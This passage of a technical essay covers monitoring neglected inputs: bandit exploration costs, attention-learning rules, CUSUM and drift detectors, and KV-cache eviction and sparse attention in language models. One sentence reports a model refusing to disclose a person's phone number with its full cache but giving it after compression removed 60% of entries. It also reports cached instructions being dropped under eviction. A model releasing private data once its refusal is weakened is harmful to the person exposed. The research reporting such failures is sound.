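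Besson and colleagues describe two more exceptions from earlier work. If all arms change at once, observing the arm in use is enough to detect the change. If arms can only get worse, a neglected arm cannot become the best unnoticed. Neither exception applies to the factory, where sensor 58 became useful without any change in the readings of sensor 1.

Monitoring takes fewer observations when each one gives information about several inputs. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such problems. In one test, 12 arms form a ring and each pull also reveals the rewards of the two neighbours, so four forced pulls cover all 12. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, with between about 9 and 660 changes on average, the paper's method had lower regret than existing methods, and its lead was largest when changes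 were rare. Letting the learner work out which arms to probe, instead of probing them in turn, shortened the delay before it detected a change.

### What monitoring costs in the factory

A simple calculation shows how these quantities trade off. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the system ignores N sensors and reads each of them at random in a fraction r of all time steps, at a cost of c per reading. In each step there is a probability h that one of the ignored sensors becomes relevant. Until the system reads that sensor it loses L per step, and one reading is enough to put things right. The average wait is 1/r steps, so the cost per step is about

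c · N · r + h · L / r

The first term is the cost of reading and the second the cost of changes not yet noticed. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

r* = √(h · L / (c · N))

and the total is then 2√(c · N · h · L). With 100 ignored sensors, a cost of 1 per reading, a change every 10,000 steps on average and a loss of 4 per step, r* is 0.002.

| Share of steps in which each sensor is read | Cost of reading | Cost of unnoticed changes | Total per step |
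|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nearly 4 in the long run | nearly 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0004 | about 100 |

At the best rate, the system reads one ignored sensor every five steps, so it reads each one about once every 500 steps. This costs a tenth as much as never looking and 1/250 as much as reading everything. Reading the sensors in a fixed rotation halves the average wait, and readjusting the rate then lowers the total cost to about 0.28.

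The total grows with the square root of N. With four times as many sensors it only doubles, to 0.8, because the best response is to read each sensor half as often and accept longer delays. Huang and colleagues set their rate of forced exploration by the same kind of balance. The loss from probing is proportional to the probing rate, and the loss from delay is inversely proportional to it. Their best rate is also a square root, of order √(A · Υ · log T / T).

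Noisy readings mean that one is rarely enough. If the system needs k readings of the relevant sensor, the average wait becomes k/r, and both the best rate and the total cost rise by a factor of √k. For k = 10, the system should read each sensor in about 0.6% of steps, at a total cost of about 1.26. It can do better by following up only the readings that look odd. If one normal reading in 20 looks odd and leads to ten more, reading costs rise by half and the total by only 22%, to about 0.49. This works only if the relevant sensor looks odd the first time. AdSwitch, an algorithm that Besson and colleagues describe, also concentrates its probes. It sometimes picks a size of change to look for and pulls one arm many times in a row.

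The assumption that a reading reveals relevance is a more serious problem. Pulling a bandit's arm reveals the reward, but a reading from sensor 58 means little unless the system also learns whether the machine had a fault. When faults are hairline cracks, c has to include an inspection. If that multiplies c by 25, the total rises about fivefold, to roughly 2 per step. Monitoring is still worthwhile in this example, but it saves only about half the loss.

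### When nobody knows how often things change

The table partly addresses critics' objection that the best reading rate, r*, depends on how often the environment changes, h, which the designer of a learned filter usually doesn't know. Reading twice or half as often as r* raises the cost by only a quarter, and because r* grows with the square root of h, the designer would have to misjudge h by a factor of four to be that far off. Even if the designer thinks changes are 100 times as common as they are, the total cost is about 2 per step, half the cost of never looking.

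A learner can also adjust its monitoring as it goes. In *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024), the learner probes less often the longer it goes without an alarm. It pulls every arm once in each probing session, and the sessions come at times roughly proportional to 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on after the last alarm. After t rounds without an alarm, the number of rounds used for probing and the wait until the next session, which can delay detection, are both of order √t. This schedule gives nearly the best possible regret without knowledge of the number of changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues instead raise the probing rate with the square root of the number of restarts so far.

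The guarantee from Gerogiannis and colleagues requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart, though their method still worked well in experiments that did not enforce the spacing. Another method, MASTER, was supposed to handle unknown change rates across a wide range of problems. Huang and colleagues report that its test fails to trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds, and Gerogiannis and colleagues report that an error invalidates its published proof.

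Beyond a certain point, more frequent changes also call for less monitoring. The formula for r* holds only if the system usually notices one change long before the next. Without that assumption, the share of time the system is unaware of a change is h/(h + r), and the best rate becomes √(h · L / (c · N)) − h. In the factory, the best rate rises as changes become more frequent, until they come about every 100 steps. It then falls, and reaches zero when they come every 25 steps, because each discovery goes out of date before its benefit makes up for the monitoring it required.

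Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, finds a similar rise and fall in a more general model, where a decision-maker pays to check on a world that switches at random between two states. The best policy eventually settles into checking at regular intervals or stops checking for good. Which one happens can depend on the decision-maker's initial beliefs. Someone who is too uncertain at first may never find a check worth its cost, while a better-informed person facing the same costs would keep checking forever. Barilla calls this a learning trap too, but here the person knows how the world changes and what checks cost, and makes no mistake. Background monitoring is therefore not always worth its cost. The argument for it is strongest where changes are rare, unnoticed changes do a lot of harm, and checks cost little.

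### Inputs that the system reads but gives no weight

The Garivier-Moulines bound depends on the learner seeing nothing from the arms it does not pull. Besson and colleagues set aside an earlier algorithm by Yu and Mannor because it was built for a different problem, in which the learner also receives side observations. Li and colleagues describe these as information about the rewards of arms the learner did not pull. With this information, a learner can notice an improvement in a neglected arm without pulling it.

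Many relevance filters are in this easier position. If the factory system stores all 101 readings and gives 100 of them a weight of zero, evidence about sensor 58 accumulates just as fast as it would with a weight of one. The same is true of Blakeman and Mareschal's program and Flu Trends. In these cases, the theorem sets no minimum on what a system must give up to notice a change. The system still needs to know the outcomes and use computation to test the features it gives no weight.

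That second requirement can make the bound apply again. In the hairline crack example, inspections are the scarce observations, and the system has to order some of them when it expects to find nothing. A file that a language-model agent never opens is like an arm it never pulls, so the theorem's logic applies. The theorem doesn't cover a file that is already in the agent's context but gets almost no attention weight, and opening more files at random would not correct that.

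## Waiting for surprise: anomaly detection as a trigger for wider attention

In the factory example, a system that monitors at the best rate takes about 2,000 readings from its ignored sensors between one change and the next, nearly all of them useless. To save that effort, people who prefer to wait for surprise think the system should rely on its filter as long as its predictions hold and look more widely when they fail. If an alarm went off soon after the mechanic replaced the part, one reading from each of the 100 ignored sensors might be enough to find sensor 58.

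### The Pearce-Hall rule

The psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed a rule of this kind in 1980. A cue gets attention in proportion to how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared. Chao, McGregor and Sanderson (2020), in *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning*, explain the rule, which amounts to

αₙ = |λ − ΣV|

Here αₙ is the attention a cue receives on trial n, λ is the outcome of the previous trial (1 for food, 0 for none), and ΣV is the combined prediction of all the cues present on that previous trial. The higher α is, the faster the animal learns about the cue.

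In the earlier example, an animal has learned that a light predicts food with a strength of 0.6 and a tone with a strength of 0.2, so together they predict 0.8. If food arrives, the error is 0.2, and the Pearce-Hall rule gives both cues an attention of 0.2 on the next trial. If no food arrives, the error is 0.8, and both get 0.8. Under Mackintosh's rule, which favours the better predictor, the tone can gain attention only when the light loses it. The Pearce-Hall rule raises attention to both at once, which a system needs before it has learned which cues are relevant.

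The rule's weakness is that it responds to constant noise much as it does to a recent change. If food follows a cue half the time at random, the error never goes away, and attention to the cue stays high.

### Surprise and attention in people

Animal studies have found plenty of evidence for both rules. In humans, *Attention and associative learning in humans* (Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 143 articles and found strong evidence that people attend to reliable predictors, but little that they attend to uncertain ones. However, participants in most of the experiments could learn to predict the outcome perfectly, so little surprise remained to sustain attention under the Pearce-Hall rule.

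Chao and colleagues later found both effects with one procedure. Their participants played a soldier predicting an outcome, such as attack or retreat, from a pair of national flags. Some flags always went with the same outcome, while others went with two outcomes equally often. In a second stage, each pair combined a reliable flag with an uncertain one and led to a new outcome, so both flags were equally informative. People learned more about the uncertain flags when the first stage had included four of them, but more about the reliable flags when it had included eight uncertain ones. Chao and colleagues suggest that exploring uncertain cues takes effort, and that people fall back on familiar predictors when there is too much to explore. If so, surprise may widen attention least after a large change, when many cues become uncertain at once.

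Torrents Rodas (2020) used an eye tracker to study sudden surprise in *Prediction error and overt attention to relevant and irrelevant cues*. Sixty people learned which mouse button to press when shown a letter, which predicted the correct button, and a coloured circle, which did not. For half of them, the correct buttons for two of the four letters then switched. These people looked at the uninformative circles more often than the control group did. In a second study, the outcomes became random partway through. People then looked longer at both kinds of cue and lost their preference for the one that had been informative. This fits a hybrid model that multiplies the attention values from Mackintosh's rule and the Pearce-Hall rule.

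Looking at a cue more doesn't always mean learning more about it. *Mechanisms Underlying the Accuracy of Stimulus Representations*, by Lagator, Muñiz-Diez and colleagues, reports that findings in humans are consistent for eye movements but mixed for learning. In one experiment it describes, people looked longer at pairs of cues whose usual outcome followed only 70% of the time, but later learned about those cues no faster than about reliable ones, and perhaps more slowly. Participants also received feedback after every choice in the training stages, which showed them any change in outcomes.

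### How CUSUM works

An engineered system needs an explicit rule for how much surprise should trigger wider attention. A standard rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), introduced by Page in 1954. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, note that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay for a given false alarm rate when the designer knows the distributions before and after the change.

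Suppose the factory system predicts every hour whether a fault will occur, and an inspector checks each prediction. Normally 10% of the predictions are wrong, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 50%. CUSUM works in four steps.

1. For each new observation y, divide its probability after the change by its probability before, and take the logarithm. A wrong prediction scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and a right one scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.
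2. Add the score to the running sum.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached a threshold h, raise the alarm.

As a formula, with p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities before and after the change, the sum after observation k is

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + ln(p₁(yₖ) / p₀(yₖ)))

In the following sequence, the change comes after the sixth check.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
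|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Sum | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.65 | 5.26 |

The single error at check 2 has no lasting effect. With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at check 10, and with a threshold of 5, at check 12. The reset keeps a good record from delaying the alarm. Without it, 100 consecutive correct predictions would lower the sum to about −59, and the system would need 37 consecutive wrong ones just to get back to zero.

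The threshold h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. After the change, the sum rises by about 0.51 per check on average, so the delay is roughly h/0.51 checks. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ checks. Raising h from 4 to 8 therefore increases the delay from about 8 checks to about 16, but increases the minimum average wait for a false alarm from 55 checks to almost 3,000. The higher threshold is a good choice when the longer delay is acceptable.

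CUSUM is much less effective against changes it was not designed for. If errors rise from 10% to only 20%, the sum still falls by 0.15 per check on average, and an alarm comes only after a chance run of errors. In this example, the sum tends to rise only when the error rate exceeds about 27%.

Liu and colleagues adapt the test for cases where the distributions are unknown. They estimate the normal average from the first observations, then add up how far later ones exceed it, less a small tolerance. A second sum does the same for decreases. In bandit problems, they add forced exploration so that the detectors for rarely pulled arms receive enough data.

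### Choosing what to test

CUSUM can run on any sequence of numbers, such as the system's errors, outputs or inputs. Each choice causes the detector to miss some kinds of change.

| What the detector tests | The inputs change | The relation changes | The task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's errors | Catches it if accuracy falls | Catches it if accuracy falls | Catches it only if somebody scores the system on the new task |
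| The system's outputs | Catches it if the outputs change too | Misses it if the inputs look the same | Misses it |
| The inputs the system uses | Catches changes in those inputs | Misses it if those inputs look the same | Misses it |
| All raw inputs | Catches any change, given enough data | Misses it if the inputs look the same | Misses it |

An anomaly detector can catch the switch from Y = X₁ + noise to Y = X₂ + noise only by checking prediction errors. When the owner of the apple sorter starts to care about bruises, even that check fails unless someone gives the detector data on which apples the owner now rejects.

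Testing errors may also miss a feature that has just become useful, even though it detects when an old one stops working. Suppose sensor 58 starts to predict half of the faults that sensor 1 has always missed. Sensor 1 works as well as it ever did, so the error rate doesn't rise and no alarm goes off, although the system could now do better by using sensor 58.

Error detectors also need the true outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that these are often late or missing, so people who run deployed models commonly track the inputs instead. But a change in the inputs doesn't by itself show how well the model now performs. For example, recorded incomes might fall because poorer customers have signed up, or because a software fault now records missing incomes as zero. Leest and colleagues reproduce each kind of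 change on older data with known outcomes and measure how the model would perform. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

Even when outcomes are available, standard detectors can do badly. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several error-based detectors on artificial data streams after trying to tune each one to give no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, gave none only at a threshold that made it miss every change in one set of streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. The calibrated detectors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Such alarms are usually treated as a signal to retrain, but that was the wrong response here because the relation between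 inputs and outcomes had not changed.

### Alarms about features the model barely uses

A detector that tests every raw input can detect the widest range of changes, but it also has the most opportunities for false alarms. If the factory tests each of its 100 ignored sensors once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it can expect five false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 100 tests. That reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a day, but the chance of at least one over 30 days of independent tests is still 78%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring cycles, found that the correction cut false alarms substantially but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes. A popular measure called PSI gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

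Many alarms are correct but unimportant. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four datasets, including one on bank marketing and one on hospital readmissions, in which the inputs clearly changed but accuracy did not fall by a meaningful amount. This is a loose standard, since a fall of up to 4.8 percentage points counted as harmless. All five standard shift detectors scored at least 0.9 at separating old data from new, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own test also raised an alarm on every dataset with at least one of the two models it was applied to.

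Some researchers conclude that an alarm should require evidence of harm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the alarm is meant to go off only if the model's running average loss exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. Other methods try to detect harm without true outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. By these standards, a change in a feature with almost no weight is harmless and should not trigger an alarm.

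A harm-based alarm is sensible for checking whether the current model still works, but it is the wrong standard for finding newly relevant features, which by definition had little or no weight before. It compares the model with its own past performance and ignores how well a better model could now do. An error estimator trained on old data has a further problem, because it learned which inputs lead to errors under the old relation. If sensor 58 had nothing to do with errors then, the estimator did not learn to react to it.

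The practical compromise is to respond to the two kinds of alarm differently. Evidence of harm can justify retraining the model or switching it off. A change in an unused feature justifies only a low-effort check of whether the feature now helps to predict outcomes, so a system can tolerate many more false alarms of this kind. An operator who tests features one at a time learns which one to check, but *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) acknowledges that its feature-by-feature test misses changes that appear only in combinations. For example, two sensors that used to rise together might start to move in opposite directions while each one's readings look normal on their own.

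### Refreshing a language model's cache when it is uncertain

A recent method applies the same idea inside a language model. To save time, sparse attention reads only a selected part of the KV cache at each step. Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, use the model's uncertainty about the next token to decide when this is no longer good enough. They measure it by the entropy

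H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and about 0.5 when two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%.

Their method, SparseRepairer, normally uses sparse attention. When the entropy reaches a threshold and at least eight tokens have been generated since the last refresh, it reprocesses all of those tokens with full attention. It then replaces their keys and values in the cache and chooses the next token from the corrected probabilities.

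One of their experiments shows why timing matters. They ran the model Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems with full attention and switched to sparse attention only at the most uncertain 15% of steps. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7%. When they switched at the same number of randomly chosen steps, it fell only to 81.1%.

Most of the loss came from the cache, where keys and values computed under sparse attention carry errors forward to later steps. These inherited errors alone lowered the score by 8 points, while reading too few tokens at the uncertain step itself lowered it by 1.2. Using full attention only at that step recovered just 2.8 of the 10.8 points lost. By the time the model became uncertain, the cache already contained errors from earlier sparse attention, so the method has to correct the cache as well as widen attention.

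For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the main results on the same problems compare this trigger with a fixed-schedule refresh, which is closer to background monitoring.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Refreshes per answer | Cache reading relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 86.2% | 5,213 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sparse attention only | 67.6% | 13,025 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Refresh every 16 tokens | 82.6% | 8,225 | 514 | 0.89 |
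| Refresh when entropy reaches 0.5 | 85.6% | 6,624 | 409 | 0.64 |

Sparse attention on its own read more of the cache than full attention did, because its answers were much longer. SparseRepairer corrected 90 answers that sparse attention had got wrong, and in 88 of those cases the sparse run had reached the length limit. Refreshing at random moments, about as often as SparseRepairer does, gave accuracy 3.2 to 3.8 points lower. SparseRepairer's advantage over a fixed schedule is smaller elsewhere, and the two often tied on a coding benchmark. On 87 long problems, SparseRepairer matched full attention's accuracy in 23.6% less time and was 7.9% faster than the fixed schedule.

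Waiting for surprise worked well here, in conditions that suit it. The full cache stays in memory, so the model can always widen its attention, and entropy under sparse attention predicted entropy under full attention very well. But entropy measures uncertainty, which may be low even when the model has skipped the one token that would change its answer. Guan and colleagues found that sparse and full attention mostly agree when entropy is low, though they tested this on mathematics problems, where nothing changes partway through to make a neglected token newly relevant.

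### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to the distribution a model was trained on. The detector usually has to learn this only from examples from that distribution. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can do this in general, however much training data it has.

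One reason is that the best detection rule depends on how common the new conditions are, which cannot be learned from training data that all come from the old ones. Suppose a sensor reads high 10% of the time in the old conditions and 60% of the time in the new ones, and a detector must judge each reading separately. If half of the readings come from the new conditions, the best rule is to flag every high reading, which gives an error rate of 25%. If only a tenth do, that rule has an error rate of 13%, and flagging nothing is better, with an error rate of 10%.

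This problem arises whenever the old and new distributions overlap. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without overlap, for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also identify realistic conditions in which detection can succeed, such as when the new images differ clearly from the old ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

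Later work has softened the result somewhat. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to common measures of detector performance and again find both impossibility theorems and practical cases where those theorems don't apply. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of success. Roughly, they let the amount of data needed depend on the problem instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every problem. Several negative results then become positive, though a designer may not know in advance how much data is enough.

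These theorems are about judging single inputs. A change-point test combines many inputs, so it would soon detect that a sensor had gone from 10% high readings to 60%, even though no single reading is conclusive. Combining inputs doesn't help when only their relation to the outcome has changed.

### The detector as a relevance filter

Critics of waiting for surprise object that a detector also selects what to look at, and may have the same blind spots as the system it protects. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a simple example. A network learns to classify points with two features, x₁ and x₂, which both lie within a few units of zero in the training data. Only x₁ affects the answer, so the network can learn to ignore x₂. If it then receives the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1,000, a detector that relies on the network's internal features may not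 flag the point as unusual, because the network has discarded x₂.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a large class of detectors test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether it comes from a new distribution. Where the learned features don't distinguish old inputs from new ones, no threshold can fix the detector. Even where the features do distinguish them, the best way to measure distance between features depends on what the new inputs are like, which the designer doesn't know.

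One response is to use data that the network has filtered less. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) notes that many detectors use the network's second-to-last layer, which has learned to keep what separates the known classes, and uses an earlier layer instead. Another is to train the network so that its internal features respond to every change in the input. The 2020 paper on uncertainty estimation does this, but warns that it can make accurate classification harder because the network must then represent differences that are irrelevant to the class.

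Supporters can also reply that a detector has an easier task than the filter, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, and the wider search can find out what. An error detector with reliable feedback does this without reading sensor 58. But if nobody checks for hairline cracks, the error detector has no errors to add up, and a detector on sensor 1 receives only normal readings. A detector on all 101 sensors might pick up a change in sensor 58, but the system would then have to keep reading the sensors it was supposed to ignore.

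## Keeping everything and selecting at the moment of use

Storing a reading usually takes far fewer resources than analysing it. In the factory, people who want to discard nothing would record all 101 sensors, keep the readings on disk, and choose which ones to use each time the system decides whether to issue a warning. They think ignoring an input does little harm as long as the system can go back to it, and that the lasting damage comes from discarding it.

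A system that stores all its inputs still has a relevance filter, because it can't analyse all of them for every decision. It applies the filter when it reads the stored data instead of when it stores them, so an input passed over for one decision is available for the next.

Transformers are a good test of this view because engineers have built both kinds of filter for the KV cache. Eviction deletes entries, while sparse attention can skip them without deleting any.

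### Why engineers delete cache entries

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, give the size of the cache for one conversation as

2 · L · H · d · n · p bytes

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. L is the number of layers, H is the number of key-value heads (the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer), and n is the number of tokens. Each key or value consists of d numbers of p bytes each. The example model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number. Each token takes about 0.33 MB, so a context of 131,072 tokens takes 42.9 GB. All users share the model's weights, which take about 140 GB, but each conversation needs its own cache, so ten conversations of this length would need about three times as much memory as the weights.

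### How eviction chooses what to delete

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used rules. H2O keeps a running total of the attention each cached token has received. When the cache is full, it deletes the tokens with the lowest totals, but reserves some space for recent tokens. SnapKV scores each earlier token by how much attention it receives from the last few tokens of the prompt, which often contain the user's question, and keeps the tokens with the highest scores.

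Suppose a model has read a maintenance log with four facts, and each fact takes up one cache entry. The cache has room for two. The user first asks which sensor predicts faults, and later asks what the mechanic replaced. The weights below are invented, and the example leaves out H2O's reserved space.

| Entry | Attention from two later lines of the log | Attention from the first question | H2O total | Attention the second question would pay |
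|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 predicts faults | 0.40 + 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| The machine is in hall 2 | 0.30 + 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| The mechanic replaced the gearbox | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| The shift ended at six | 0.20 + 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Both rules keep the first two entries and delete the gearbox entry, which has the lowest score under both. With the full cache, the gearbox entry would have received 94% of the attention for the second question. After the deletion, softmax divides the attention between the two remaining entries, whose weights rise from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.75 and 0.25. The weights still add up to 1, so nothing in the calculation shows that an entry is missing, and the model may answer as if the log had never included a gearbox.

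Real caches, however, can keep some information about a deleted token. Each layer and head has its own entries, so a method may delete a token from one head's cache and keep it in another's. Later entries can also carry information about earlier tokens, because the model computes them after attending to those tokens.

### What deletion does to later questions and instructions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, ran a real version of this two-question test with the model Llama-3.1-8B and SQuAD, a collection of short passages that each come with several questions. Accuracy stayed high when the model reread the passage and SnapKV compressed the cache afresh for each question. It fell considerably when SnapKV compressed the cache for the first question and the model reused it for the others. The model, passages and questions were the same, so the loss came from what SnapKV had deleted.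 *KVzip* also compares, for one passage, how much attention each cache entry received under two different questions. Entries that received a lot under one question often received little under the other.

It is therefore important for SnapKV to compress only after a question arrives, but a system answering many questions would have to reprocess the text for each one. Kim and colleagues also tested several methods by compressing the cache before any question arrived. After deleting only 10% of the entries, H2O, SnapKV and a related method became noticeably less accurate on tasks that required finding a specific sentence, key or piece of code.

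Instructions can disappear in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested five eviction methods, including H2O and SnapKV, on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. They compressed only the cached instructions, deleting an increasing share of them. Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With the simplest method, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, Llama3 almost always obeyed instructions about language under light compression but soon stopped as compression increased. Performance dropped earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one. The results also depended on the model and the method, so a good average score is weak evidence that a particular instruction will survive.

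This happens partly because some instructions depend on a few crucial tokens, and partly because the methods delete more of some instructions than of others. In a follow-up experiment with two instructions, the models kept following the main one even under heavy compression when it came last, but soon began to ignore it when it came first. Giving every instruction the same share of the cache reduced the damage to the neglected one and only slightly harmed the other. But equal shares are not enough. One of the five methods already deleted the two instructions at nearly equal rates and still did badly because it kept the wrong tokens within each.

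All of these instructions applied from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to one that becomes relevant later. A rule for an emergency that hasn't happened yet seems even more likely to be lost, since nothing in the conversation has led the model to attend to it.

Bilal and colleagues measured more directly how far an eviction score is from ideal. After Mistral-7B had generated its answers, they used its actual queries to work out which cache entries had been worth keeping. This selection is an oracle, because no real method has access to future queries when it deletes entries. They compared it with the selections of methods that use only the prompt. Replacing the prompt's queries with a forecast of future ones brought the selection closer to the oracle's. The forecast helped more on examples where the prompt's queries had differed more from the later ones, though this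 correlation was moderate on one benchmark (0.57) and weak on another (0.28).

### Better guesses about what to keep

Some researchers accept deletion and have developed better ways to choose what to delete. KVzip, a method by Kim and colleagues, does this without guessing the next question. It gives the model the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the context itself, and scores each cache entry by the highest attention it receives. It first deletes the entries that the model hardly uses to reproduce the text. In the maintenance log, the cache entries for the gearbox would get a high score because the model needs them to repeat the third line.

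Scoring takes about twice as much computation as reading the text, but KVzip does it only once and can then reuse the cache for any question. In tests on 12 benchmarks, it could delete up to 70% of the cache with almost no loss of accuracy, though there were exceptions, including one retrieval task that lost accuracy at that level. Even when a model can still reproduce the text from the compressed cache, it may behave differently. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to give out a person's phone number with the full cache but gave it after KVzip had removed 60% of the entries.

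Bilal and colleagues use simulation instead. Their method, LORE-KV, has the model write a few short continuations of the prompt and saves the queries that arise as it does so. It then estimates how much deleting each entry would change the result of attention for those queries. If an entry has weight a and value v, and the output of attention is o, deleting the entry and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

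a / (1 − a) · (v − o)

An entry therefore matters if it gets a substantial weight and its value differs from the output. LORE-KV averages this effect over the simulated continuations, keeps the entries with the highest scores, and discards the continuations before the real answer begins.

On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Mistral-7B scored 42.5 with its full cache. It scored 35.9 with only 128 entries per head, chosen using the prompt's own queries. One simulated continuation raised this to 39.8, and several raised it to 40.3, which recovers about two thirds of the loss. The process took roughly 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as a strong method without simulation.

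These continuations are the model's guesses about how the current conversation will go on. If the user has asked about sensors, most of them will be answers about sensors, and they will do little to protect information about the gearbox from deletion. Simulation helps with a shift between reading and answering, but much less with a change of task that the conversation gives no sign of. Bilal and colleagues list irreversible deletion as a limitation and suggest recoverable caches as a next step.

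*QEvict*, by Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2026), is a cache of that kind. It divides the stored tokens into groups of eight and ranks the groups by the attention they have accumulated. It keeps the top groups at full precision, rounds the middle ones to 2 bits per number to save space, and deletes only the lowest. The model can still attend to the rounded groups, so they continue to accumulate attention and can return to the top tier if they become important, although the rounding errors remain because the original numbers are gone.

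Garg and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with a full cache to measure how much attention went to entries that each policy would have deleted. With a fifth of the memory, a policy that could only keep or delete entries would have deleted those that received 64.8% of the attention, compared with 35.7% for the three-tier policy with the same memory. Most groups that were important stayed important. Only about 6% of groups returned to the top tier after a long period of inactivity under the method's own ranking, and about 1% did under an ideal ranking. Deletion is therefore harmless for most of the cache, but the score cannot be used to predict which low-ranked groups will be needed later.

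With a twentieth of the memory, QEvict beat the best deletion method on LongBench by 9.7 points on Llama and 4.7 on Mistral. With a fifth of the memory, it averaged 87.6 on the retrieval benchmark RULER, against 86.4 for the best deletion method and 90.0 for the full cache. It did much worse on one test with many similar keys (77.8 against 99.0), perhaps because rounding blurs the differences between them. In a speed test with the faster of two attention programs, it used 30% less memory than the full cache but generated text at 41% of the speed.

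### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Sparse attention goes further by keeping every entry. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a 2025 technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version in which a small extra network, the "lightning indexer", chooses what the main model reads. For each new token t, the indexer gives every past token s a score

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a small number of indexer heads. Each head j has its own query qⱼ for the current token, and kₛ is a key that the indexer computes for the past token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weight wₜⱼ sets how much head j counts for the current token. If two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and their query-key products are 2 and −1, the score is 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 0 = 1.4.

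The main model then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 131,072-token context. Scoring and selection repeat for the next token. In the maintenance log, the gearbox could score too low to be selected when the user asks about sensors and still score highest when the user asks about the mechanic.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model and trained it in two stages.

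1. In the warm-up stage, the main model keeps using full attention and its weights stay fixed. Only the indexer learns. Its target is the main model's attention to each past token, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to 1. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this target and the softmax of the indexer's scores. This takes 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. In the sparse stage, the main model reads only the selected 2,048 tokens and learns to predict text under that restriction. The indexer continues to imitate the main model's attention, but only over the tokens it has selected. This takes 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

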